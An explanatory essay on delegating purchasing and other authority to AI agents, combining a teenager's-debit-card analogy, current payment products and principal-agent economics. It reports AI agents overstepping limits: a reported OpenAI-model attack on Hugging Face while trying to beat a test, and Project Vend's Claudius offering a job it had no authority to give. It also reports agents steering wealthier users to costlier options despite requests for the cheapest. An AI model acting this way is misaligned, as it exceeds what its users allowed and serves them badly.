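# Delegating authority to AI agents: the principal-agent problem, the teenager with a debit card, and graduated trust

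## The debit-card comparison and what it means to delegate

To delegate is to give someone else the power to act on your behalf. People delegate to employees, brokers and lawyers, and during 2025 and 2026 they began delegating to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for a user, such as buying, sending or deleting things. Economists use the term "principal" for the person or firm that delegates. The principal gains time but gives up some control, and has to decide how much to give up and when. A common answer borrows from the way parents handle a teenager's first debit card.

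Suppose a parent gives a teenager a debit card loaded with $100, which stops working when the money runs out. The parent sees each purchase on a phone, has to approve some of them, such as online orders, and can cancel the card at any moment. After a few months without trouble, the parent loads $200 instead. This arrangement has five features, and each has a counterpart for an AI agent.

| Working part | The teenager's card | The AI agent |
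|---|---|---|
| Prefunded limit | $100 on the card | A spending cap, often with limits on merchant and duration |
| Visibility | The parent sees each purchase | A record of what the agent bought or did |
| Approval for some purchases | The parent agrees before an online order goes through | An approval gate: a point at which the agent must stop until a person agrees |
| Cancellation | The parent blocks the card | Revocation: withdrawing a permission so that later actions under it fail |
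| A limit that grows | $200 after a good few months | Graduated trust: widening the agent's authority in steps as evidence of good performance accumulates, and narrowing it when performance falls |

Companies already offer most of what the right-hand column lists. In November 2026 Google began adding an Agents page to Google Wallet, where users can view and manage everything they have bought through Gemini, Google's AI model (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026, *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*). The payments company Stripe offers a wallet for agents through its Link service. The agent files a spend request with some context about the purchase, the user approves it on a phone or on the web, and Link then releases a one-time card or token that can carry limits on amount, currency and merchant (Hill, *Giving agents the ability to pay*). The growing limit is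 still mostly planned. Stripe intends to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking, but for now a person reviews each request.

The prefunded limit is the part of the comparison that fits AI agents least well. A teenager with $100 on a card can lose at most $100. Link's one-time cards draw on the cards and bank accounts in the user's wallet, so the spending limit is a rule that the payment company enforces. If the user sets that limit carelessly, no prepaid balance caps the loss.

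### Where the comparison appears

The comparison has no known originator. It circulates in several versions, and they do not all make the same point.

In one version of the comparison, the agent gets its own credit card with "strict, parental-style controls". *Visa, Mastercard, PayPal Fuel Agentic AI Commerce Boom*, an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, made this comparison in 2025, when Visa and Mastercard announced their first payment tools for agents. The user decides when the card is active, what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, and only that agent can use the card.

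Another version of the comparison is about the cardholder. Jeetu Patel, president and chief product officer of the networking company Cisco, gave it in August 2026 on the Chain of Thought podcast episode *Parenting Your AI Agents for Best Results* (2026). He said agents are like teenagers, very intelligent and resourceful but with "no fear of consequence" and an unreliable sense of right and wrong. In his example, a teenager told only to go out and have fun may end up taking drugs, but the same energy becomes useful if someone sets boundaries and is ready to step in when the teenager starts to cross one. Patel was answering a question about an attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He saw no malice in the attack and said the agent was following orders to beat a test.

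Patel did not mention a debit card, and his remedy does not fit easily with one, because a card limit is a fixed rule. He argued that agents are clever enough to get round fixed rules, and that software should instead monitor an agent as it runs and intervene when it drifts from the original intent. Cisco sells security products of this kind, so his argument calls for some caution. His objection also applies more strongly to some fixed rules than to others. *Your AI Agent Has a Shopping Problem. Here's the Intervention*, a blog post by the developer Berg, compares writing a spending rule into the agent's standing instructions to "asking a teenager to please not use your credit card". The agent may ignore or misread such a request. A cap that the card network enforces does not depend on the agent's cooperation, although it cannot distinguish a sensible purchase from a foolish one.

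The closest anyone has come to applying teenage banking directly to software is Allowance, a one-person company founded in 2026 that makes virtual cards for AI agents. Its founder, Dasmer Singh, used to be head of product for Cash App Families, where he built financial products for teenagers and their parents. According to *Allowance*, a company profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator, users can cap the amount, restrict the merchant, approve or refuse a purchase as it happens and revoke access at any time. Singh had asked an agent called OpenClaw to book a reservation. It got through the booking pages, then asked him to paste in his credit card number, which left him to choose between giving it full access to the card and giving it none. The profile never compares agents to teenagers, but "allowance" is the American term for pocket money, and any parent with a teen banking app would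 recognise the controls.

The debit-card comparison makes two claims. The first is about the controls, and it is easy to check against products. The second is that an agent, like a teenager, shows through small purchases whether it is fit to make larger ones. There are reasons to doubt that a clean record with small sums predicts much about large ones.

### The parties to a delegation

A teenager's debit card involves the parent, the teenager, the shop and the bank. Delegating to an AI agent adds a fifth party, the provider, which is the company that trains or runs the agent and has interests of its own.

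The user is the principal, who gives the instruction, supplies the money and lives with the result. The AI agent does the work but has no money at stake. The provider's interests may differ from the user's, and its income can depend on what the agent buys. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4% of each transaction. Merchants found this expensive, the process was prone to errors, and OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes no cut from its newer wallet for now.

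Delegation also involves the merchant and other third parties, such as the person who receives an email the agent wrote. With ChatGPT Wallet, the merchant keeps control of prices, delivery and returns. A merchant can also refuse to deal with agents at all, which few shops do with teenagers holding valid cards. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Meta's agent, Muse, from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November 2026. Fraud systems can also mistake a legitimate agent for a thief and decline the payment.

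Under a partnership that Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026, Visa handles fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of a card payment after a dispute), according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Users would choose the spending caps, permitted merchants and approval requirements.

With this many parties involved, any of several could be responsible for a bad purchase. Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, quotes a 1995 interview in which Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab predicted that people would question who is responsible when an agent buys something its user does not want. The question was still open in November 2026. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, found no rule that settles which party bears the loss when an agent stays within its budget but still gets the purchase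 wrong.

### From an instruction to an action

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that responds to text with text. On its own, the model can recommend headphones but cannot buy them. On Chain of Thought, Patel lists what an agent adds to the model: a file describing skills, a file serving as memory, a scheduler that starts tasks at set times, and access to tools. A tool is anything the agent's software can operate for the model, such as a search engine, a web browser, an email account or a payment service.

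The parts work in a loop. At a company event in June 2026, Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer telling ChatGPT to find wireless headphones under $150.

1. The software passes the instruction to the model, along with a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model writes out a request to use one of them, here a search for headphones in that price range.
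3. The software runs the search and feeds the results back to the model as text.
4. The model compares the results, chooses a pair and writes its next request, to open the shop's page and put the headphones in the basket.
5. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the checkout and needs a means of payment.

In *Visa wants to give AI your credit card to buy groceries* (O'Brien, 2025), Forestell complained that early agents were good at finding things but left the user to pay. The payment companies' fix is a token, a substitute card number linked to the user's real card. The agent can spend with the token without holding the real number, and the payment company can attach conditions to the token.

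Forestell's customer fixed only the kind of product and the maximum price. The agent would choose the brand, the seller, the delivery date and whether to buy from a shop that accepts returns. An agent's discretion is the set of choices it may make without asking. A spending cap barely limits that discretion, since a $149 pair that the customer dislikes would still pass every check the card can perform.

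People also delegate more than money. Personal agents read email, place orders and pay bills. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* quotes a cybersecurity expert, Hed Kovetz, who would like that help but will not give a commercial agent access to his inbox, bank details or health records. He fears that outsiders could exploit the agent, or that it could go beyond his instructions. An inbox has no balance that runs out, so the limits have to take another form. Conor Bronsdon, who hosts Chain of Thought, lets his own agent draft, archive and delete email but not send it, because he does not trust his own instructions to be consistent enough. He might later allow it to write to people already in his contacts. This follows the debit-card pattern, but limits kinds of action instead of dollars. The user has to decide which actions are dangerous, and some people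 would worry more about deleting email than sending it.

### How much authority agents hold at the end of 2026

Consumer agents can now make payments, but the most prominent new product does not let them do so alone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026. At first it works through dots, which Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) describes as the company's always-on AI agents. The central rule in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) is that every purchase, however small, requires a security check.

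The user adds a card once. When a dot finds something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network issues a token only after that. The token has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the business sees the real card details. The user keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

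This is like a parent who approves every purchase, however small. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, but the wallet is open only to adults in the United States who pay for the Pro subscription and hold an eligible American card. Google is moving in the same direction for a wider public. In mid-November it made Gemini's task mode, which carries out jobs for the user and had cost $19.99, free in six countries. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that in the United States the mode can pay by card through Visa and Mastercard tokens.

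Mercury, which provides accounts and cards to companies, already issues cards that an agent can use at an online checkout with no person involved. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, the customer sets a spending limit, and the agent cannot raise it, create new cards or access any card the customer did not give it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* points out that an employee with a company card has more latitude, because the employee can explain an unusual charge or ask for an exception. A teenager with a debit card can do the same by phoning home from the shop.

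OpenAI expects its rule to be temporary. In the announcement, which Steele quotes, the company predicts that users will eventually hand purchases over entirely by approving them in advance within spending limits, categories or time periods. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, thinks this change is certain and right, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, however, doubted that many people would let an agent check out for them before they had seen enough transactions succeed.

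Forestell has made the best-known forecast of how that would happen. In April 2025 he told O'Brien that agents would at first ask the buyer to confirm a particular airline ticket, and that over time they might get the freedom to "go spend up to $1,500 on any airline". In June 2026 he told an audience in San Francisco that he still expected people to approve most purchases to begin with. He asked them to imagine doing that a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?"

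Visa stands to gain from agents that buy freely, and products have yet to match Forestell's forecast. Nineteen months after he first made it, ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with Visa, American Express and Mastercard, still requires the buyer to approve every purchase. The debit-card comparison is also imperfect, because a parent has usually looked at what a teenager bought before raising the limit. In Forestell's 2026 version, the agent itself proposes the change after a thousand approvals, by which time the user may have stopped reading the requests.

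## The economics of hiring someone you cannot fully watch

A user who has stopped reading an AI agent's approval requests is in much the same position as an employer who cannot watch an employee all day. Both face what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully see what they know or do. In the economists' papers, the agent is a person, such as an employee, a broker or a doctor. Most of the theory dates from the 1970s to the early 1990s, when economists were trying to explain wages, insurance policies and the ownership of companies.

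### What delegation costs

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that nobody could expect company directors to watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" they would give their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) opened *Theory of the Firm* with this passage and then asked what the problem costs. They assumed that owners and managers each pursue their own interests, so a manager will not always choose what is best for the owner.

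Their measure, the agency cost, is the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and the residual loss. Bonding means giving assurances that the agent will do no harm or will pay for any harm done. The residual loss is the money value of whatever gap remains between the agent's decisions and the ones that would be best for the principal.

Suppose a woman living abroad pays a manager to look after her rental flat. She spends $600 a year on an accountant who checks the manager's books, and the manager spends $200 a year on a policy that would repay her if he ran off with the rent. He still calls the first plumber who answers the phone and lets the flat stand empty longer than she would, which costs her another $700 a year. The total agency cost is $1,500 a year. If a second $600 audit would cut the residual loss from $700 to $300, she would spend $600 to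 save $400, so she is better off tolerating some sloppiness.

Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation, so the $100 limit on a teenager's card counts as monitoring even if the parent never looks at a statement. They also thought agency costs arise wherever people work together, and gave the writing of their own paper as an example.

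### Hidden information and hidden action

The flat's owner cannot tell an honest manager from a crook before she hires him, or see how hard he looks for a plumber afterwards. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called the first problem hidden information and the second hidden action. Their older names, adverse selection and moral hazard, come from insurance, and Arrow thought they properly fitted only special cases.

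Insurance is the clearest example of hidden information, because a customer often knows better than the insurer how likely a claim is. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, high-risk customers buy more cover and low-risk customers buy less. The insurer can respond by screening, which means offering a choice that leads customers to sort themselves by risk. For example, it can charge less per dollar of cover to customers who accept a higher deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. People who expect to claim tend to avoid that deal.

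In signalling, the better-informed side moves first. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (2005) distinguishes signalling from screening by timing: a worker who earns a qualification before anyone offers a contract is signalling, while one who earns it in response to an offer is being screened. Either way, the qualification is informative only if unsuitable people find it harder to get. Screening also leaves some people with a worse deal. In Arrow's worked example, a telephone or power company has to make its deal for light users slightly less attractive than it could be, or heavy users would take it too. Similarly, careful insurance customers may accept less cover than they would like in order to get the lower rate.

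Hidden information can also concern the work itself. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the Finnish economist Bengt Holmström (2016) recalls meeting this problem in his first job, as a 23-year-old mathematician at the conglomerate Ahlstrom. The company sent him round its factories to collect data for a planning model that would advise head office on investment. Unlike him, the factory staff knew what their plants could do. They wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory the money it wanted, and the data came in slowly. After some months he suggested giving up on the model.

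Arrow's clearest example of hidden action is a visit to the doctor. The patient goes because the doctor knows more, and for the same reason cannot check whether the doctor is being as careful as possible. The patient cannot reliably judge from the result either, since people sometimes recover despite careless treatment or die despite careful treatment. The standard remedies for hidden action are to tie pay to results or to monitor the work. Doctors and patients fit the theory almost perfectly, except that doctors' fees, as Arrow observed, do not depend on whether the patient gets better. Malpractice liability makes up for this only in extreme cases, and much of the remaining incentive to be careful comes from professional ethics and reputation.

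### How much of the pay should depend on results

Tying pay to results has a cost of its own, and a small model shows where it comes from. Imagine the owner of a market stall who hires someone to run it. The owner sees the week's takings but not the seller's effort. Takings equal effort plus noise:

x = e + noise

Here e is effort, measured by the dollars it brings in during an average week. The noise stands for weather, passing trade and luck. It averages zero and has variance v. The owner pays a fixed sum a plus a share b of the takings:

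pay = a + b·x

Effort costs the seller c·e²/2, so each extra dollar of sales is harder work than the one before. The seller also dislikes uncertain income, and r measures how strongly. The best share can be derived in four steps.

1. The seller decides how hard to work. A little more effort adds b to expected pay and c·e to the cost of effort. The seller stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c. The fixed sum has no influence, because the seller receives it in any case.
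2. The share exposes the seller to luck. Pay now has variance b²·v, and the seller would give up r·b²·v/2 to have a steady income instead.
3. Pay only moves money between the two, so it drops out of their joint gain. What remains is e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·v/2. Putting in e = b/c gives b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·v/2.
4. The joint gain is largest where its slope with respect to b is zero: 1/c − b/c − r·b·v = 0. Solving for b gives the best share.

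b = 1/(1 + r·c·v)

If the owner could see effort, the seller's pay would not need to depend on luck. The owner would demand e = 1/c, the level at which one more dollar of sales costs exactly a dollar of effort, and pay a fixed wage for it. When the owner cannot see effort, the seller chooses b/c, a fraction b of that level. When r·c·v = 1, the best share b is one half, so effort is half of what it would be under full observation.

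For example, suppose c = 0.001, r = 0.004, and weekly takings typically vary by $500 either way (a standard deviation of $500, so v = 250,000). Then r·c·v = 1.

| Seller's share of takings | Average takings | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | $250 | $31 | $31 | $188 |
| 50% | $500 | $125 | $125 | $250 |
| 75% | $750 | $281 | $281 | $188 |
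| 100% | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Fixed wage, effort visible | $1,000 | $500 | $0 | $500 |

A seller with no share of the takings does nothing, while one who keeps them all works as hard as the owner wants, but the cost of bearing so much risk wipes out the gain. The best contract gives the seller 50% and produces only half the gain that full observation would. Half of the $250 shortfall comes from weaker effort and half from the risk the seller still carries.

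The formula can also be used to value better information. If the owner could halve the variance, r·c·v would fall to 0.5 and the best share would rise to two thirds. The joint gain would rise by $83 a week, to $333, so the owner should pay at most $83 a week for the improvement.

These results depend on the seller's dislike of risk. If r = 0, the best share is 100%, and the seller in effect rents the stall for a fixed fee. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk. Few people can be indifferent to risk. Arrow gives the example of a tenant farmer who is too poor to promise a fixed rent, because a bad harvest would ruin him, so he shares the crop with the landlord instead.

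The contract is a straight line, meaning the seller earns the same share of every sale, because this removes the temptation to delay sales. With a bonus for reaching a monthly target, a seller who is far short on the 28th may hold back sales to get a head start on the next month. In his lecture, Holmström explains that he and Paul Milgrom proved in 1987 that straight-line pay is the best possible contract when the agent can keep adjusting effort along the way, although the proof needs special assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk.

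### Which signals belong in the contract

The stall's owner can judge the seller by more than the takings. A friend might report that the seller was on the phone, or the neighbouring stalls might have had a poor week too. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that basing pay on an extra signal improves the contract if and only if the signal adds information about what the agent did beyond what the output already reveals.

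His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks. When the running time is all anyone can observe, the best contract in his worked case produces half the effort that full observation would. He then adds a component that can fail no matter what the repairman does. If an inspection can establish which part broke, the contract should pay the repairman more when the fault lay outside his control.

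A signal can therefore be useful if it bears directly on effort, as the friend's report does, or if it helps separate effort from luck, as the neighbours' takings do. Those takings belong in the contract even though the seller has no control over them. Adding a coin toss would only increase the risk, because it provides neither kind of information.

The rule also explains why some facts should be left out. Suppose that good locks make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. The size of the loss then adds no evidence about the customer's precautions beyond the break-in itself, so the best policy charges a fixed deductible after any burglary and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

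Noisy information about an agent's work can still be useful. Holmström concluded that even "the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides if the information costs nothing to collect and use. If it does cost something, the principal can investigate only after bad results, or check at random.

However, the theorem does not show how much a signal is worth, and using one is rarely free. Arrow pointed out that a contract with many conditions costs money to write, understand and verify. In 1979 Holmström cited the detail in real contracts, such as clauses on strikes and natural disasters, as support for his result. Five years later Arrow pointed to health insurance, where the rules for sharing costs with patients are far simpler than the theory can explain. It is therefore safer to use the theorem to judge whether a signal is relevant than to predict what contracts will contain.

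### When the job has more than one part

The stall's owner probably cares about repeat business as well as this week's takings. Customers who feel cheated will not come back, but a seller on a high commission has little reason to worry about that. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) extended the linear contract to jobs with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure.

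Holmström and Milgrom began with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. In the model both effects can occur, depending on how the tasks compete for the teacher's time. If an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other, a stronger reward for test scores means the teacher gives up more pay for each hour of creative teaching. The school can then encourage creative teaching by rewarding it directly, which requires some measure of it, or by weakening the reward for test scores.

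In the extreme case, the second task is essential and nobody can measure it. Holmström and Milgrom use the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily see whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. A bonus for finishing on time would make the builder focus only on the deadline, so the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

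Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only beyond it, whereas the stall seller did nothing without a share of the takings. Under their assumption, someone on a fixed wage will put in a moderate amount of effort and direct it wherever the employer asks, so a fixed wage can sometimes be best.

In his lecture, Holmström describes two notorious cases of strong rewards going wrong. In Atlanta's public schools, investigators found cheating at 44 out of 56 schools on a 2009 test and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales every day, and some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. Holmström picked these scandals because they fit his argument, and they go further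 than neglecting the unmeasured task, since the staff faked the measure itself.

In the electronics industry, some firms sell through their own employees and others through independent representatives on commission. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied this choice in the 1980s. According to Holmström and Milgrom, the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure what each salesperson sold. The employees earned fixed wages and could not sell other firms' products, which fits the theory's suggestion that restricting an agent's choices can substitute for incentive pay. The finding is a correlation, but it comes from ordinary business decisions rather than a handful of disasters.

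### What no contract covers

The discussion so far has assumed that the principal and the agent can write down in advance everything that matters to their bargain. Hart (2016), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes how he and Sanford Grossman came to doubt this in the summer of 1983. They were wondering why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it, since there would be little reason to buy if a contract could cover every case.

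Real contracts are vague in places and omit some situations entirely. The agreement with the flat's manager may list the repairs he can order and the most he can spend on each, but it probably does not cover what to do if the tenant wants to sublet to a cousin or the neighbours propose sharing the cost of a new roof. Watching the manager more closely would not fill these gaps, because nobody wrote a rule for him to follow.

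Someone still has to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart called the power to do so the residual control right and identified it with ownership. The owner of the flat decides about the sublet because it is her flat and she has not signed that decision away. This also answers their question about firms, since a company that buys its supplier gains the right to decide what happens to the supplier's machines in situations that no contract covers.

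People leave gaps in contracts partly because filling them is expensive and partly because they cannot describe good work until they see it. Arrow noted that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. Even when a contract rewards good judgement, the parties cannot write down what that judgement will require.

### What the theory assumes about the agent

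The agent in these models is a simplified human being. The contracts depend on several assumptions about that person:

- The agent has goals of their own. Levinthal, in *A Survey of Agency Models of Organizations*, names conflict between goals as one of the two basic features of the theory, alongside incomplete information. Ross (1973) gives the agent and the principal separate preferences, which each tries to satisfy as far as possible.
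- Beyond some point, effort is unpleasant. Otherwise the stall seller would need no share of the takings.
- The agent wants money and responds to it. A larger share produces more effort, and a badly chosen reward produces the wrong kind.
- The agent fears loss. This makes strong incentives expensive, and it also gives deductibles, penalties and the threat of dismissal their force.
- The agent understands the contract and works out the best response to it. The principal knows the agent's tastes well enough to predict that response.
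- The agent can refuse. The contract has to leave the agent at least as well off as the next best offer would.

The first of these is doubtful for software. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, but that its principal still suffers a residual loss.

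## Where an AI agent's choices part from its user's interests

An employee who does a poor job may be lazy, greedy or overcautious, and economists designed contracts around such motives. Software may not have these motives, but it still makes choices that its user would reject. Suppose someone asks an AI agent for wireless headphones under $150 and receives a $149 pair that she dislikes. She may have forgotten to mention that she wears glasses. The model may have learned in training to recommend more expensive products to people who seem well off. The provider may earn a commission from the shop. Or the agent may have misread the product page.

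An agent may act against its user's interests because of incomplete instructions, learned tendencies, the interests of providers and platforms, or error, and these causes need different remedies. Ending a sales commission, for example, won't help an agent that misreads web pages. But the user sees only the headphones the agent bought, and often cannot tell what went wrong.

### Instructions that leave things out

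*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify the website, products or customers, or rule out any marketing methods, so the agent has to make these choices itself.

A person hired for the job would face the same gaps in the instructions, and the law expects human agents to fill them with a reasonable guess at what the principal wants. Kolt thinks AI agents will need similar rules of interpretation. Developers could also train agents to be unsure of their user's goals, so that they ask more often, but each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save.

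The developer who trains the model has the same difficulty at an earlier stage. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer writes a rule that scores what the model does, and training adjusts the model towards higher scores. No scoring rule covers every situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared this to the incompleteness of contracts in 2019, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) builds on the comparison. In Hadfield and Koh's view, an AI agent optimises something, but nobody can be sure what.

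In Hart's theory, the owner of a flat decides whatever her contract with the manager leaves open, so she can insist that the manager phone her about a sublet. When an AI agent faces a choice during a checkout that its instructions don't cover, it will often decide without asking, and the user may never learn that there was a choice.

### Tendencies learned in training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then adjust it, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters would score highly or that fit a written set of principles. The finished model has habits that nobody chose individually, some of them hard to foresee. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that researchers had trained further to write insecure code, and which then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

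Shoppers are more likely to meet a less obvious problem, which is an agent that steers people according to their wealth. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. Each Alex made requests that gave no hint of income, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The agent could look up Alex's profile or read Alex's inbox, and then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. The flights from Denver to Chicago cost between $91 and $883. Other trials covered health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science. The options and prices never changed, so any consistent difference between the recommendations for rich and poor users had to come from what the agent had read about them.

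The researchers ran 325,000 trials on 13 models. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with usable data. The gap between wealthier and poorer users was widest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 per flight and $284 a month for insurance. Access to personal data raised the price of recommendations to wealthy users more than it lowered the price for poorer ones. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with this access recommended flights costing $85 more to wealthy users and $51 less to poorer ones. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less.

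Wealthy travellers may well want a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone does not prove harm. The trials in which users asked for the cheapest flight are better evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. For OpenAI's GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. Of the three, only Gemini, which was no longer new, disregarded the request on a large scale. But when models recommended a more expensive flight, users were rarely told that a cheaper one existed, so they would have had no reason to object.

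A dollar price cap reduced the gap to nearly zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent may read "cheapest" as the cheapest option that someone with this user's money would want. A dollar figure is less ambiguous.

Hiding the user's finances from the agent also worked, cutting flight gaps of between $92 and $198 to $17 or less. Hiding other details generally did not help and sometimes widened the gap. When GPT-5.5 could not see users' jobs, its insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. Withholding a financial profile is also of limited use if the agent can read the user's email. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a $175 gap on flights after opening only two messages, and in 97% of those trials it chose the two about money.

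The users and their inboxes were invented, and each trial was a single exchange. Priyanshu and colleagues also did not test the obvious remedy of telling the agent to ignore the user's wealth.

Asking a rival agent for a second opinion may not expose this pattern, because GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely agreed on which users should get more expensive recommendations, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. This agreement could affect whole markets as well as individual shoppers. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI shoppers' mistakes would not affect prices if every buyer were small and the mistakes were independent and averaged out to zero. Those conditions are unlikely to hold when millions of agents are built on a handful of models.

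Such habits are hard to measure because no single product is right for everyone. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues address this by sending AI agents to buy from a mock online shop. They vary the shop at random and record how the agents' choices change, so they can learn what drives a choice without deciding which choice was correct. They also expect sellers to use AI to tailor product listings to these agents, and a seller who knows an agent's habits can exploit them.

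### The interests of providers and platforms

A parent would object if a shoe shop paid their teenager 4% of whatever the teenager spent there with the debit card. OpenAI charged merchants the same percentage on sales through Instant Checkout, its former shopping feature, so it earned $6 on a $150 pair of headphones and $4 on a $100 pair. It therefore had a reason to favor the more expensive pair, and to favor shops that paid the fee over those that did not. This does not show that OpenAI acted on the incentive, but a user would have struggled to find out whether it did.

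Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. They write that the economic principal-agent framework fits AI agents less well than it first appears to, because users seldom build the agents they use. Users may also wrongly believe they have sole control.

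Advertising could make this conflict worse. Advertisers fund much of the web because people look at it. If agents do the browsing, adverts lose that audience, and Stocker and Lehr think companies may move their advertising budgets into AI development. Users can see a banner on a web page. If an advertiser instead influences how a developer trains an agent, or what information reaches the agent, users may see no sign of it.

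Kolt also warns that a user's confidential information could be used for personalised marketing or to train new models. People with the skill and money to build their own agents can protect themselves better than those who use a commercial agent as it comes. Even so, commercial agents could shift some power towards consumers, because an agent that compares many shops makes it easier to leave any one platform.

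Stocker and Lehr offer an argument and do not measure how often shadow principals influence an agent's choices, which would be hard to infer from purchases alone. In trials by Priyanshu and colleagues, agents steered wealthy users towards more expensive flights even though no seller or advertiser had paid for influence. Someone who saw the same pattern in a commercial product could easily blame a commission that did not exist.

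### Plain error

Sometimes nobody gains from an agent's bad decision. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a well-documented case. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model owned a vending machine and had to "generate profits" from it.

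The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. For a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, so it could see what each item had cost and check prices with a web browser. Anthropic also told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which it considers one of the most effective changes. Customers paid more and waited longer, but loss-making weeks largely disappeared, partly because customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

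Claudius still made some strange decisions. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 hourly wage was below California's minimum. It also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that a man named Mihir was now the chief executive.

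Claudius gained nothing from any of this. Kolt observes that economists usually worry about a human agent's motivation, whereas the problem with an AI agent is often its competence, especially on tasks unlike those in its training. Incentive theory is little help when an agent is trying to do the right thing and failing.

Yet many of the errors favoured whoever was talking to Claudius. Anthropic suspects this was because the models were trained to be helpful, and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This makes it hard to separate errors from learned tendencies. It also makes the errors easier to exploit than random ones, because people can learn to provoke a mistake that reliably goes in their favour, as Anthropic's employees did with the tungsten.

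### Why a bonus does not work on the agent

A larger share of the takings made the market-stall seller work harder, but it has no effect on an AI agent unless someone has trained or instructed the agent to value money. Kolt considers whether developers should do this and concludes that it could backfire. An agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, so developers would have created the problem that bonuses are meant to solve. A bonus also wouldn't supply missing knowledge, such as the law on onion futures that Claudius needed to be told about.

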